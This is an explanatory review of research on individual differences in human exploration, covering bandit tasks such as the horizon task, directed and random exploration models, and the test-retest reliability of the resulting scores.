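# Do people and animals explore consistently across tasks? Evidence on a general drive to explore, and what it implies for trained agents

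## What exploration is and how it is measured in an individual

In the study of decision making, exploration means choosing an option partly for what one can learn from it, not only for the reward one expects. Exploitation means choosing the option that currently looks best. Everybody does both, but people appear to differ in how much they do of each. One diner orders the same dish for years, while another works through the menu. It is less clear whether the person who tries new restaurants also tries new jobs, or whether a short computer game in a laboratory could identify that person. Psychologists have studied this by giving the same people several tasks and comparing their scores.

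### A cost now for a possible gain later

Suppose a visitor to a city has a favourite restaurant, where an evening is worth 5 points to her. A new place has opened across the street. As far as she knows, an evening there is equally likely to be worth 8 points or 1, which averages 4.5. If she leaves town tomorrow, she should go to her favourite, because the new place is worth half a point less on average and she won't be able to use what she learns there.

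With six evenings left, however, she should expect to do better by trying the new place. Six evenings at the favourite give her 30 points. If she tries the new place on the first evening and then returns every night to whichever of the two proved better, she can expect 37 points: 4.5 on the first evening and 6.5 on each of the other five (half the time 8, half the time 5). Even with two evenings left, exploring gives her an expected 11 points, compared with 10 at the favourite.

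Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, draw the same contrast between a short stay and a long one. They add that computing the best policy is infeasible in most cases. The example above is easy only because one dinner shows how good the new restaurant will always be. If quality varies from one evening to the next and restaurants change over time, the visitor has to consider every possible run of good and bad dinners together with every later choice, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. People and animals must therefore use shortcuts, and individuals could differ in which shortcuts they use and how heavily they rely on them.

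Researchers usually study this problem in the laboratory with the bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and can learn their average rewards only by choosing them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *Increased random exploration in schizophrenia is associated with inflammation* describes a version in which participants repeatedly chose one of three boxes on a screen and received between 1 and 100 points each time. Each box's average reward drifted over time, so a player who kept choosing one box would not notice if another became better.

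### Two ways to explore, and one rule for both

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, distinguished two shortcuts. Directed exploration is a bias towards the option about which less is known. Random exploration comes from variability in choice, which sometimes leads a person to take the option that looks worse and learn something by accident. Random exploration fits the definition of exploration less well, since a person who picks at random is not seeking information. It still counts as exploration because choices become more random when information is worth more. Participants with six choices left sought information more and chose more randomly than participants with only one.

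One formula covers both. For a choice between a familiar and a new option, the probability of taking the new one is

P(new) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × ΔV + u × ΔU)))

Here ΔV is the value advantage of the new option, its estimated reward minus that of the familiar one. ΔU is its uncertainty advantage, for example the difference between the standard deviations of the two estimates. The value weight w sets how strongly differences in expected reward affect the choice. The uncertainty bonus u sets how strongly greater uncertainty about an option favours choosing it, or counts against it if u is negative. When the sum in the inner bracket is zero, both options are equally likely to be chosen, and as the sum grows, the probability of choosing the new option approaches 1.

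Suppose a new option looks 6 points worse than the familiar one and has a standard deviation 10 points larger. A person with a value weight (w) of 0.2 and no uncertainty bonus (u = 0) picks the new option 23% of the time. She would pick it 5% of the time if w were 0.5 and 43% of the time if w were 0.05, so a small value weight produces random exploration. She would also pick it 43% of the time if w stayed at 0.2 and u were 0.09, but then she would be choosing it because the unknown attracts her.

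Studies use different terms for the value weight, and some scale the uncertainty bonus differently. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, call the value weight "value-guided exploration". This label can mislead, because a person with a high value weight sticks closely to whatever looks best and so explores less randomly. Other papers call the same number "inverse temperature", including *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), which applies the rule to people and to language models. Others report the temperature itself, where a high value means more random choices. In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, the temperature divides the whole sum, including the uncertainty term, so the exploration bonus there corresponds to u divided by w. Two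 studies of the same choices can therefore use "uncertainty bonus" for different quantities.

For one of their tasks, Witte and colleagues use "random exploration" more narrowly, to mean only variability in choices that grows with total uncertainty. A person chooses erratically while both options are unfamiliar and more consistently as she learns about them. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, a study of children and adolescents, uses a cruder measure, the fixed share of choices in which a player is equally likely to pick any option, including those she already knows are bad.

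### From one person's choices to a number

To fit the model to a person, a program uses the rewards she saw to calculate what a learner would believe about each option on each trial. It then searches for the values of the weights w and u that would have made her choices most probable. These values are her fitted parameters.

One kind of trial is not enough to separate w from the bonus. In the example above, the person with w = 0.05 and no bonus and the person with w = 0.2 and a bonus of 0.09 both took the new option 43% of the time, so those choices can't distinguish them. On trials where the two options look equally good and the difference in uncertainty is the same as before, the first person takes the new option half the time and the second takes it 71% of the time. Fitting works to the extent that a task contains enough trials of both kinds.

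The "what a learner would believe" step needs a theory of learning as well. A common choice is the Kalman filter, which Witte and colleagues use for two of their three tasks. After each reward the estimate moves part of the way towards what the player has just seen:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reward − old estimate)

The fraction K is the variance of the player's current belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the payouts. If the belief has a variance of 100 and the payouts a variance of 16, K is 0.86 and one reward nearly replaces the old estimate. When the variance of the belief has shrunk to 4, K is 0.2. Witte and colleagues set the variance of the payouts to the value that actually generated the rewards instead of fitting it to each person, so they assume that every player knows how noisy the machines are. A participant who forgets, or learns more slowly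 than the filter, will look like someone with a low value weight.

To check the procedure, researchers simulate the choices of players with known weights, fit the model to those choices and see whether they can recover the weights. For a two-option task, Witte and colleagues found correlations between true and recovered weights of 0.81 to 0.90 with 80 rounds of play, and of 0.88 to 0.94 with 180. These correlations are respectable, but they show only that the method works on players who follow the model.

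Real players may be influenced by things the model leaves out, and the effects of those influences are then counted as randomness. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids a restaurant because a former partner has just walked in. The diner has a clear reason, but a scientist who doesn't know about the former partner will record the decision as noise. To measure this effect, Wang and Wilson showed participants the same choice twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. The two answers matched more often than they would have if the variation were purely random. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability in random exploration was a fixed response to what was on the screen. That leaves at most 86% as random, and some of that may have orderly causes unrelated to the screen.

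Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, studied the same problem with more data (1,392 people and over a million trials) and with neural networks, which can detect patterns the simple formula misses. Fitted to each person separately, the simple formula predicted 79.9% of choices when a player had one choice left and 73.7% when six were left. Networks that were given the player's identity reached 81.9% and 75.9%. Both figures rose by about two points, so the gap between them stayed at about six. If the extra variability with six choices left had followed a pattern that the formula missed, the networks should have narrowed the gap. The value weight therefore seems to reflect real randomness in large part, along with some habits, memory lapses and private reasons that the model doesn't capture.

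### Counting instead of fitting

Researchers can measure exploration without a model by counting choices. The most common count is the switch rate, the share of trials on which a player picks a different option from the one she picked on the previous trial. In *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* (Anvari, Billinger and colleagues, 2024), 678 people did a bandit task. Their average switch rate was 0.36, and individual rates ranged from 0 to 1.

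Counting switches requires no theory of learning, so a mistaken theory cannot distort the count. But the count combines behaviour with different causes. A player who leaves a machine because its payouts have collapsed, or who returns to an old favourite, is exploiting, yet both moves raise the switch rate. Someone who alternates between two machines out of boredom gets the highest possible score. A player who tries a newly discovered machine a second and third time may be exploring, but those repeat tries do not count as switches.

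Some tasks allow better counts. When a player has seen two samples from each of two machines, choosing the one with the lower average is a fair sign of randomness. When she has seen one sample from the first machine and three from the second, choosing the first is a fair sign of directed exploration. Wang and Wilson report both counts beside the fitted parameters, and the two methods agree in their group averages. They could still rank individuals differently, which would matter for comparisons between people.

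### What a correlation between two tasks looks like

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely people's relative standing on one task matches their relative standing on another. Computing it involves converting each score to its distance from the group average in standard deviations, multiplying each person's two distances, and averaging the products. r ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (a perfect match), and 0 means that the two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship. Adding ten points to everyone's score on one task does not change r.

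The numbers are easier to judge as counts of people. This example uses 100 people from the upper half of the group on the first task and assumes that scores on both tasks follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Of those 100, how many are also in the upper half on the second task | Share of variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 56 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 49% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the first task predicts whether someone will explore more than most on the second hardly better than a coin toss. At 0.3, a researcher can easily detect the link with a few hundred participants, but 40 of every 100 people in the upper half on the first task fall in the lower half on the second, so the score is too unreliable for advising an individual. At 0.7, the two tasks rank most people similarly, with plenty of exceptions. Anvari and colleagues took 0.2 as the minimum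 for treating two tasks as measures of the same thing, but noted that some methodologists think this is too low.

### Why one would expect a general tendency

An exploration trait is a stable difference between individuals in how much they explore, visible across tasks. An exploration drive is a tendency, shared by nearly all members of a population, to seek information. Its strength may or may not differ between individuals.

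Much existing research largely assumes that the trait exists. Psychiatric researchers relate scores from a single task to symptoms. For example, *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking* links less directed exploration to more anxiety and depression. Cognitive scientists use the same tasks to study how people learn and choose. Behavioural ecologists study the trade-off in foraging animals, which must decide whether to stay with a known source of food or look for another.

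Before testing whether people explore consistently across tasks, Anvari and colleagues gave reasonable grounds for expecting that they do. Many settings involve the same trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and models of it rely on the same few principles, such as reducing uncertainty. Some brain regions are repeatedly involved in these decisions. Evolution may also have played a part, since a mechanism inherited from animals that searched for food might also serve for newer kinds of search, such as looking for a job.

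The brain evidence is mixed, however. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic pulses to inhibit a region at the front of the brain, which reduced participants' directed exploration but left their random exploration unchanged. This suggests that exploration depends on at least two mechanisms, so a person could do a lot of one kind and little of the other.

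Everyday explore-or-exploit problems also differ in whether a rejected option remains available. A diner who dislikes a new restaurant can go back to her favourite the next night, but an applicant who turns down a job offer usually cannot get it back. Witte and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, individual differences in bandit tasks may extend to choices such as picking a restaurant but not to searching for work.

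## The horizon task and other bandit tasks

In an ordinary bandit task, it is hard to tell why a player tried a particular machine. Suppose she has played 20 rounds with two slot machines and chosen the better-paying one 17 times. The other machine now looks worse and is less familiar. If she picks it in round 21, she may want to learn more about it, or she may just have been careless. Nearly every player's choices create this ambiguity, because people return to the machine that pays more. Earlier studies disagreed about whether people seek information in such tasks at all. Wilson and colleagues thought the link between low reward and low familiarity might be one reason, and they designed the horizon task to remove that link.

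### Four forced choices, then a free one

In the horizon task, a player sees two slot machines and plays either a short game of five rounds or a long game of ten. Each payout is a number between 1 and 100, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 around the machine's average. One machine averages 40 or 60 points, and the other's average is 4 to 30 points higher or lower. The averages stay fixed during a game, and the instructions tell the player so. Each game uses a new pair of machines.

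In the first four rounds, a green square shows the player which machine she must play. In some games she plays each machine twice (equal information), and in others she plays one machine once and the other three times (unequal information). All the payouts stay on the screen, so she doesn't have to remember them. After the fourth round she chooses freely, once in a short game and six times in a long one. The horizon is the number of free choices ahead, and the screen shows it from the start.

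Because the experimenter decides how often the player sees each machine, the less familiar machine now looks better about as often as it looks worse. The player still knows less about it, since estimating a machine's average from one payout gives a standard error of 8 points, compared with 4.6 points for three payouts. Familiarity and apparent value stay separate only for the first free choice, because after that the player's own preferences decide what she sees. Wilson and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on the first free choice of each game. Each participant played 320 games, so the main data came from 320 of their 2,400 rounds.

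In a short game, the player can't use anything she learns from her one free choice. If she picks the less familiar machine anyway, she may enjoy uncertainty or may not be paying attention, and if she avoids it, she may dislike unknown odds. A long game is the same up to that choice, but five more follow. Subtracting her behaviour in short games from her behaviour in long ones should leave the part that depends on information being useful. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, which used the task to study a drug that acts on noradrenaline, explains that the short games control for differences in people's attitudes to ambiguity and in how variable their choices are generally.

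The subtraction measures exploration only if a longer game changes nothing else about how people choose. A player might also take less care over the first of six choices than over the only one she gets, and her carelessness would count as random exploration. Wilson and colleagues found that choices became less noisy as long games went on, but this could mean either that players explored less or that they took more care, since each choice became a larger share of those remaining.

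### The model of the first free choice

Wilson and colleagues describe the first free choice with four quantities. The probability of choosing a given machine is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + α × ΔI + B × Δs) / σ))

ΔR, the difference in reward, is the average payout seen from this machine minus the average seen from the other. ΔI is 1 if this is the less familiar machine, −1 if it is the more familiar one, and 0 in games with equal information. The information bonus α is the number of points by which the less familiar machine's average can fall below the other's before the player is indifferent between the two. Δs is 1 if the machine is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, so B measures a habit of favouring one side. The decision noise σ sets how random the choice is.

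This is the formula from the previous section in different units. The value weight is 1/σ, and the uncertainty bonus is α/σ.

The horizon task measures directed exploration as the information bonus in long games minus the bonus in short games, and random exploration as decision noise in long games minus decision noise in short games.

In this invented example, a player with no side bias has a bonus of 1 point and noise of 5 in short games, and a bonus of 8 points and noise of 8 in long games.

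| First free choice of the invented player | Short game | Long game |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the less familiar machine when it looks 6 points worse | 27% | 56% |
| Takes the less familiar machine when it looks 6 points better | 80% | 85% |
| Takes the machine that looks 6 points worse when she has seen both twice | 23% | 32% |

Both kinds of exploration contributed to the rise from 27% to 56%. She would have taken the worse-looking, less familiar machine 35% of the time if only her noise had risen, and 60% of the time if only her bonus had risen. The 60% is higher than the actual 56% because, without the extra noise, she would have followed the bonus more closely.

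Choice counts also separate directed from random exploration. Averaged over the first two rows, the player chooses the less familiar machine 54% of the time in short games and 71% in long ones. Extra noise alone would have left that average at about 53%, because it makes her choose this machine more often when it looks worse and less often when it looks better. A rise in the average is therefore a sign of directed exploration. The third row gives the count for random exploration.

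### How many people showed each effect

Wilson and colleagues originally tested 31 Princeton students, with an average age of just under 20, and report results for 30 of them. The information bonus was larger in long games for 25 of the 30 (83%), and decision noise was larger for 28 (93%). In long games, the students chose the less familiar machine half the time when it looked 8 points worse, so on average they treated learning about it as worth about 8 points. The test statistic for the bonus implies that the average increase was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual increases, a large effect.

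Wilson and colleagues also simulated a player who follows the best possible strategy. That player's bonus grows with the horizon too, but the students' bonuses were larger. The best strategy has no decision noise. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the students' noise may partly make up for a badly set bonus, since someone who misjudges the value of information will sometimes try the right machine by accident.

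If five in six people seek more information when it becomes useful, the tendency is close to universal in this group. A larger study found it less common. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, tested 82 students at the University of Arizona and scored them by counting choices. In long games compared with short ones, 57 students (70%) chose the worse-looking machine more often and 47 (57%) chose the less familiar machine more often. If the horizon had no effect, about 41 would have done so on each measure by chance.

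The averages follow the same pattern. Choices of the worse-looking machine rose clearly, from 28.8% to 35.5%, while choices of the less familiar machine rose from 51.5% to 54.9%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Differences in scoring between the studies may explain part of the gap, and a noisy score will give some people the wrong sign. Still, the support for a shared tendency towards directed exploration is weaker than the original experiment suggests. The Arizona students also had no general liking for the unknown, since in short games they were almost exactly indifferent between the familiar and the unfamiliar machine.

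### The restless bandit and the two-armed bandit

Eight years before the horizon task, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, gave 14 people a task called the restless bandit. It is called restless because the average payouts of its four slot machines keep drifting up and down, so exploring never stops being useful. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* gives the commonly used settings. In each round, a machine's average moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.8 points and is also pulled slightly towards 50. After a machine has gone ten rounds without a visit, its average has typically moved about 8 points from where the player would expect it to be.

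People cope with this fairly well. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, participants played 300 rounds per session. They chose the best of the four machines at chance level at first, 49% of the time after five rounds, and 68% of the time on average.

Daw and colleagues compared three explanations of how their participants explored. In the simplest, a player usually picks the machine she thinks is best and occasionally picks at random. In the second, called softmax, her choices depend only on how much she thinks each machine is worth, so she picks a slightly worse machine more often than a terrible one. The third adds a bonus for machines she is more uncertain about. Softmax fitted much better than the simplest explanation, and adding the bonus didn't improve the fit, because the best-fitting bonus was close to zero. So the participants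 seemed to explore randomly, although 11 of the 14 said afterwards that they had occasionally tried different machines to find out which was paying best.

Daw and colleagues then labelled a choice exploratory whenever the player did not pick the machine the model estimated to be best. This covered 1,515 of 4,161 choices, or 36%. The definition is broad because it also includes slips and cases where the player's estimates differed from the model's. The missing bonus is also hard to interpret, because in the restless bandit the machines a player knows least about are mostly those she abandoned for paying badly. The horizon task's forced choices solve this problem.

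Samuel Gershman's two-armed bandit has no forced choices and no difference in game length. In the version that Witte and colleagues used, participants played rounds of ten choices between two machines, and each machine's average either stayed fixed or drifted. The model for this task treats uncertainty in two ways. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* gives it as

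P(first machine) = Φ(w₁ × V + w₂ × RU + w₃ × V/TU)

The function Φ turns the sum into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%. V is the estimated reward of the first machine minus that of the second. RU is relative uncertainty, the difference between the standard deviations of the two estimates, and its weight w₂ measures directed exploration. TU is total uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. The weight w₃ measures random exploration in the narrower sense, in which randomness grows with total uncertainty.

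A hypothetical player has w₁ and w₂ at zero and w₃ at 1, and the first machine looks 5 points better to her throughout the round. Early on, the standard deviations of her two estimates are 6 and 8, so total uncertainty is 10, V/TU is 0.5, and she picks the first machine 69% of the time. Later, the standard deviations have shrunk to 1.5 and 2, so total uncertainty is 2.5, V/TU is 2, and she picks it 98% of the time.

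### One name for several quantities

Researchers report "directed exploration" and "random exploration" for all these tasks, but they calculate them differently.

| Task | Directed exploration | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | Increase in the information bonus from short to long games | Increase in decision noise from short to long games |
| Two-armed bandit | Weight on the difference in uncertainty between the machines | Weight on the value difference divided by total uncertainty |
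| Restless bandit | Bonus added to a machine's estimated reward for its uncertainty | No separate measure; a low value weight means more random choices |

The largest discrepancy arises because the horizon task measures directed exploration by subtracting a player's bonus for unfamiliar machines in short games from her bonus in long games. A player whose bonus is 8 points in both therefore scores zero. A second player dislikes unfamiliar machines in short games (−6 points), where she can't use what she learns, and mildly likes them in long games (2 points), where she can. She scores 8. If both bring their long-game attitudes to the restless bandit, where there is nearly always a next round, the first player will have a much larger bonus. The two tasks would rank the players in opposite order even though neither player had changed.

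Random exploration has a similar problem. A high score in the horizon task means that a player's choices become noisier when the game is longer. In the two-armed bandit, the score is the weight w₃, and a higher w₃ makes choices less random if the other weights stay the same. Raising it from 1 to 2, for example, would make the invented player pick the better-looking machine 84% of the time early in the round instead of 69%. The weight measures how strongly a player responds to a difference in value after allowing for her uncertainty. It is also hard to separate from w₁, because the value difference appears in both terms. When Witte and colleagues fitted this model, the group averages in the first session were −0.01 for w₁ and 0.60 for w₃, so the term labelled random exploration captured nearly all the influence of reward.

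The size of a person's directed exploration also depends on the units. Wilson and colleagues measure the information bonus in points, whereas Witte and colleagues use the regression weight, which corresponds to the bonus divided by the noise. For the player in the table of invented choices, the bonus rises by 7 points and the weight rises by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1. If her noise had gone up to 20 in long games instead of 8, her bonus would still have risen by 7 points, but her weight by only 0.2. Two people with the same directed exploration in points can therefore differ fourfold in regression weight.

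In Witte and colleagues' data, participants on average favoured uncertain machines in the horizon task and the two-armed bandit, but avoided them in the restless bandit. This difference makes a low correlation between two tasks ambiguous, because people may explore inconsistently or the tasks may measure different quantities that researchers call by the same name. It doesn't prove that the tasks measure unrelated things.

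### From group effects to individual scores

All three tasks were first used to study how people in general explore. Wilson and colleagues wanted to know whether a longer horizon changes behaviour, so they treated each participant as a repetition of the same experiment. Zajkowski and colleagues then used the horizon task to compare conditions, measuring the effect of magnetic stimulation. Later studies compared kinds of people. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* used the task to study older adults. *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* used it to quantify individual differences, on the hypothesis that people with more severe psychosis rely more on their existing beliefs and so do less directed exploration. Others have adapted the task for rats and language models.

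Scores used to compare individuals must be much more precise than scores that are only averaged across a group. The study of older adults used 128 test games, which gives 32 for each combination of game length and information if they divide evenly. Over 32 games, a player with a 50% chance of choosing the less familiar machine will land within about 9 percentage points of 50% about two-thirds of the time. The difference between two such percentages has a standard error of 12.5 points. Averaging over 82 people reduces that error to 1.4 points, small enough to detect a modest group effect, but each person's own score still has an error of 12.5 points. The directed exploration scores of the 82 Arizona students had a standard deviation of 17.6 points, so if they played a similar number of games, chance could account for about half of the variance.

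Subtraction also discards information about individuals. The standard deviations that Sadeghiyeh and colleagues report imply that students' rates of choosing the worse-looking machine in short and long games correlated at about 0.57, so some students were more erratic than others in both. The horizon task removes this consistent difference by subtracting the short-game rate as a baseline. That makes sense for measuring the effect of the horizon, but it makes the scores less suitable for ranking people. When Witte and colleagues retested their participants after six weeks, the horizon task's scores were the least stable of the three tasks'.

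The benefits of exploring come only later, so people who care less about later rewards should explore less. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues collected their data to test this prediction. Psychologists call this lower regard for later rewards temporal discounting and measure it with choices such as $11 today or $30 in a week. The participants answered 27 such questions, and one in four received real money based on one of their answers. In a common formula, an amount A after a delay of D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today, where a higher k means more impatience. With k at 0.03, the average in this sample, $75 in 61 days is worth about $26 now.

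The prediction seemed to hold. Impatience correlated at −0.30 with directed exploration, and the theory predicts no link with random exploration, where the correlation was 0.04. With 82 people, the data are compatible with a true correlation with directed exploration from about −0.49 to −0.09, so that link could be substantial or trivial.

The headline correlation between impatience and the difference score comes almost entirely from the short games. In long games, where the theory predicts that patient people should seek more information, the correlation between impatience and choosing the less familiar machine was −0.01. In short games, where information is useless and the theory predicts no link, it was 0.35. Subtracting the short-game score reverses the sign of its correlation, and weighting each correlation by the spread of its scores gives (−0.01 × 14.3 − 0.35 × 14.5) / 17.6 = −0.30.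 Sadeghiyeh and colleagues report ten correlations with impatience, and a strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005. The short-game correlation meets this threshold (p = 0.001), but the headline correlation with directed exploration does not (p = 0.007).

The impatient students were more willing than the patient ones to pick the unfamiliar machine when they had nothing to gain from learning about it, but the patient students did not explore more when exploring could help them. The impatient students were also less accurate in short games (r = −0.33) and chose the worse-looking machine somewhat more often in long games, so the questionnaire may partly have measured how well people played.

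Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest as an explanation that impatient people may enjoy risk, and the less familiar machine is riskier. In short games, only this taste for risk would show. In long games, it would push impatient people towards the unfamiliar machine while their low regard for the future pushed them away from it, and the two effects could cancel out. The study did not measure risk-taking, so it could not test this explanation.

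## Whether an exploration score is stable over time

If exploring is a stable trait, a player who scores well above average for directed exploration in March should also score above average in May. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which people keep the same rank order when researchers measure them again later. If that order changes substantially every few weeks, the score can't reflect a stable trait. It also can't correlate strongly with anything else, including scores on a second exploration task, so a weak correlation between two tasks may only mean that one of them measures people unreliably.

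### Same order or same values

Most retest studies report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + all other variance)

The rest of the variance includes real changes in people between sessions and measurement error. A low ICC can therefore mean that people changed, that the task measured them badly, or that they hardly differed from one another.

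The ICC has two main versions. Suppose three players have information bonuses of 2, 6 and 10 points in the first session and 5, 9 and 13 in the second. The consistency version ignores the 3-point rise and gives a perfect 1, because the players kept their order and the gaps between them. The absolute-agreement version counts the rise as disagreement. The variance between the players is 16 and the variance between the two session averages is 4.5, so this version gives 16 / (16 + 4.5) = 0.78. Consistency is the right version for asking whether some people explore more than others, and Witte and colleagues chose it for that reason. Absolute agreement matters to a clinician who compares a patient's scores before and after treatment, because practice alone could have raised the second score.

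Researchers sometimes offer parameter recovery or internal consistency as evidence that a score is reliable, but neither involves testing anyone again later. Parameter recovery uses only simulated players, and internal consistency compares two halves of the same session, such as the odd and even trials.

A score can be much more consistent within a session than between sessions. Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, gave 40 adults a reversal learning task twice, one week apart, and analysed 38 of them. The player chooses between two cards, one of which wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap five times during the 160 trials. In the second session, accuracy on odd and even trials correlated at 0.84, or 0.91 after a correction for the halved number of trials. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for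 accuracy across the two sessions was 0.42. The task apparently measured quite precisely how well each person played that day, but this poorly predicted how well they played in the other session. Some of the agreement between odd and even trials may also have come from luck, since a run of misleading rewards affects both.

### What measurement error does to a correlation

Error in two measures shrinks the correlation between them. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

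observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If two exploration tasks each have a reliability of 0.4 and people's underlying tendencies correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Even if both tasks measured the same tendency, their scores would correlate at only 0.4. This calculation assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people do both tasks in one session while tired, tiredness may shift both scores in the same direction and make the tasks look more alike than they are.

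Difference scores, such as those of the horizon task, have a further problem. When the two original scores have equal variances, the reliability of their difference is

(average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If scores from two conditions each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Subtraction removes much of what the two scores have in common, but their errors add up. If each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 is error, the difference has a total variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Error makes up 0.6 of that, which leaves 0.4 for real differences between people.

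For example, in Waltmann and colleagues' data, average reaction times had an ICC of 0.75 after wins and 0.70 after losses, but the difference between them had an ICC of only 0.47.

The formula also suggests that subtraction harms the horizon task's random exploration score more than its directed exploration score. The Arizona students' rates of choosing the worse-looking machine in short and long games correlated at 0.57. If each rate had a reliability of 0.7, random exploration would have a reliability of only 0.30. The rates of choosing the less familiar machine correlated at about 0.25, so the same assumption gives directed exploration a reliability of 0.60. The assumption may be generous, because a correlation as low as 0.25 could itself mean that the rates are noisy. In Witte and colleagues' six-week retest, directed exploration had an ICC of 0.30 in the horizon task and 0.51 in each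 of the other two tasks. Subtraction may be one reason the ICC was lower in the horizon task.

### Why a strong effect can be a poor test

In 2018, Hedge, Powell and Sumner drew attention to what they called the reliability paradox. Waltmann and colleagues explain that most tasks in this field come from experimental psychology, where researchers treat differences between people as a nuisance and design tasks to reduce them. A task that has the same effect on everyone is excellent for showing that the effect exists but poor for ranking people, because their scores differ little.

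In each of two hypothetical tasks, a longer game raises the information bonus by an average of 8 points, and the error in measuring each person's increase has a standard deviation of 4 points.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of people's true increases | 2 points | 8 points |
| People whose measured increase is above zero | 96% | 81% |
| Reliability | 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 | 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.8 |

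Task A is better for detecting an effect across a group but worse for measuring differences between people. A drive to explore that is about equally strong in nearly everyone would produce results like those of Task A, so low retest reliability is not evidence against such a drive. It does make it hard to show that people have an exploration trait, meaning a stable tendency to explore that differs from person to person.

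Reliability therefore depends on who takes part as well as on the task. Waltmann and colleagues excluded two people who performed at chance, partly because their extreme scores would have increased the variance between people and might have inflated the ICC.

### What happened when people came back

Most retest studies have looked at how people learn from reward, and few have measured directed exploration. The reward-learning studies are still relevant because their models nearly always include the value weight or something very like it. The models also include a learning rate, which is the fraction of the way a player's estimate moves towards the latest reward. It works like K in the Kalman filter but stays fixed throughout the task.

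Schaaf and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, tested two groups online twice, five weeks apart. In one group, 69 people did a two-armed bandit task with 160 choices, and in the other, 47 people did a reversal learning task with 250. In the bandit task, the value weight had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.42, and the learning rates for gains and for losses both had an ICC of 0.22. In the reversal task, the ICCs were higher for the value weight (0.61) and the learning rate for losses (0.56), but about zero for the learning rate for gains. The same people's scores on short personality questionnaires had ICCs from 0.67 to 0.93.

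Simple counts were more stable than most of these parameters. The tendency to repeat a choice after a win had an ICC of 0.53 in the bandit task and 0.62 in the reversal task, and the tendency to switch after a loss had ICCs of 0.48 and 0.54.

To find out whether the tasks were too short, Schaaf and colleagues simulated players who had exactly the same parameters in both sessions. In the bandit task, the ICC for these players was 0.81 for the value weight, 0.62 for the learning rate from gains and 0.86 for the learning rate from losses. The real players' figures were far lower, so the limited number of choices can't fully explain them. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that the participants themselves varied between sessions. Mood may account for a little of this variation. In the bandit task, stress went with a higher learning rate for losses and happiness with a lower one, but neither had a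 detectable effect in the reversal task. People may also have changed strategy. A player might learn from each reward in one session and settle on a favourite after ten rounds in the next. The model would then assign her different parameters, even though the change was not in how fast she learned.

Reliability was somewhat higher over a shorter interval in London, where 50 healthy adults played a restless bandit twice, two weeks apart. Each of the four machines could produce a win, a loss, both or neither. The learning rates had ICCs of about 0.6. The ICC was about 0.5 for reward sensitivity, which determines how much a reward influences later choices and so has nearly the same function as the value weight. A parameter for purely random responses had an ICC near zero, partly because people hardly differed on it.

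The London participants also did a gambling task in which they chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 bet. They had nothing to learn, and the computer adjusted the bets to each person's preferences. The value weight in this task had an ICC of about 0.8, so over the same two weeks they were much more consistent when choosing between known odds than when learning unknown ones. The tasks differed in other ways too, so learning may not fully explain the difference in consistency.

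A second comparison from London tests more directly whether the bandit scores are informative about individuals. Each person's parameters from the first session predicted 42% of their choices in the second, compared with 25% for guessing, but this was not significantly better than using the group's average parameters from the first session. In the gambling task, people's own parameters did predict their choices better than the group average.

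*Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the design of a task can matter. Players see robots on a conveyor belt and learn by trial and error which kinds need a key press. People tend to press too readily when they could win points and to hold back when they could lose them. Earlier studies had found these biases unstable. One that retested people after 6 to 18 months found a correlation of only 0.10 between the two sessions.

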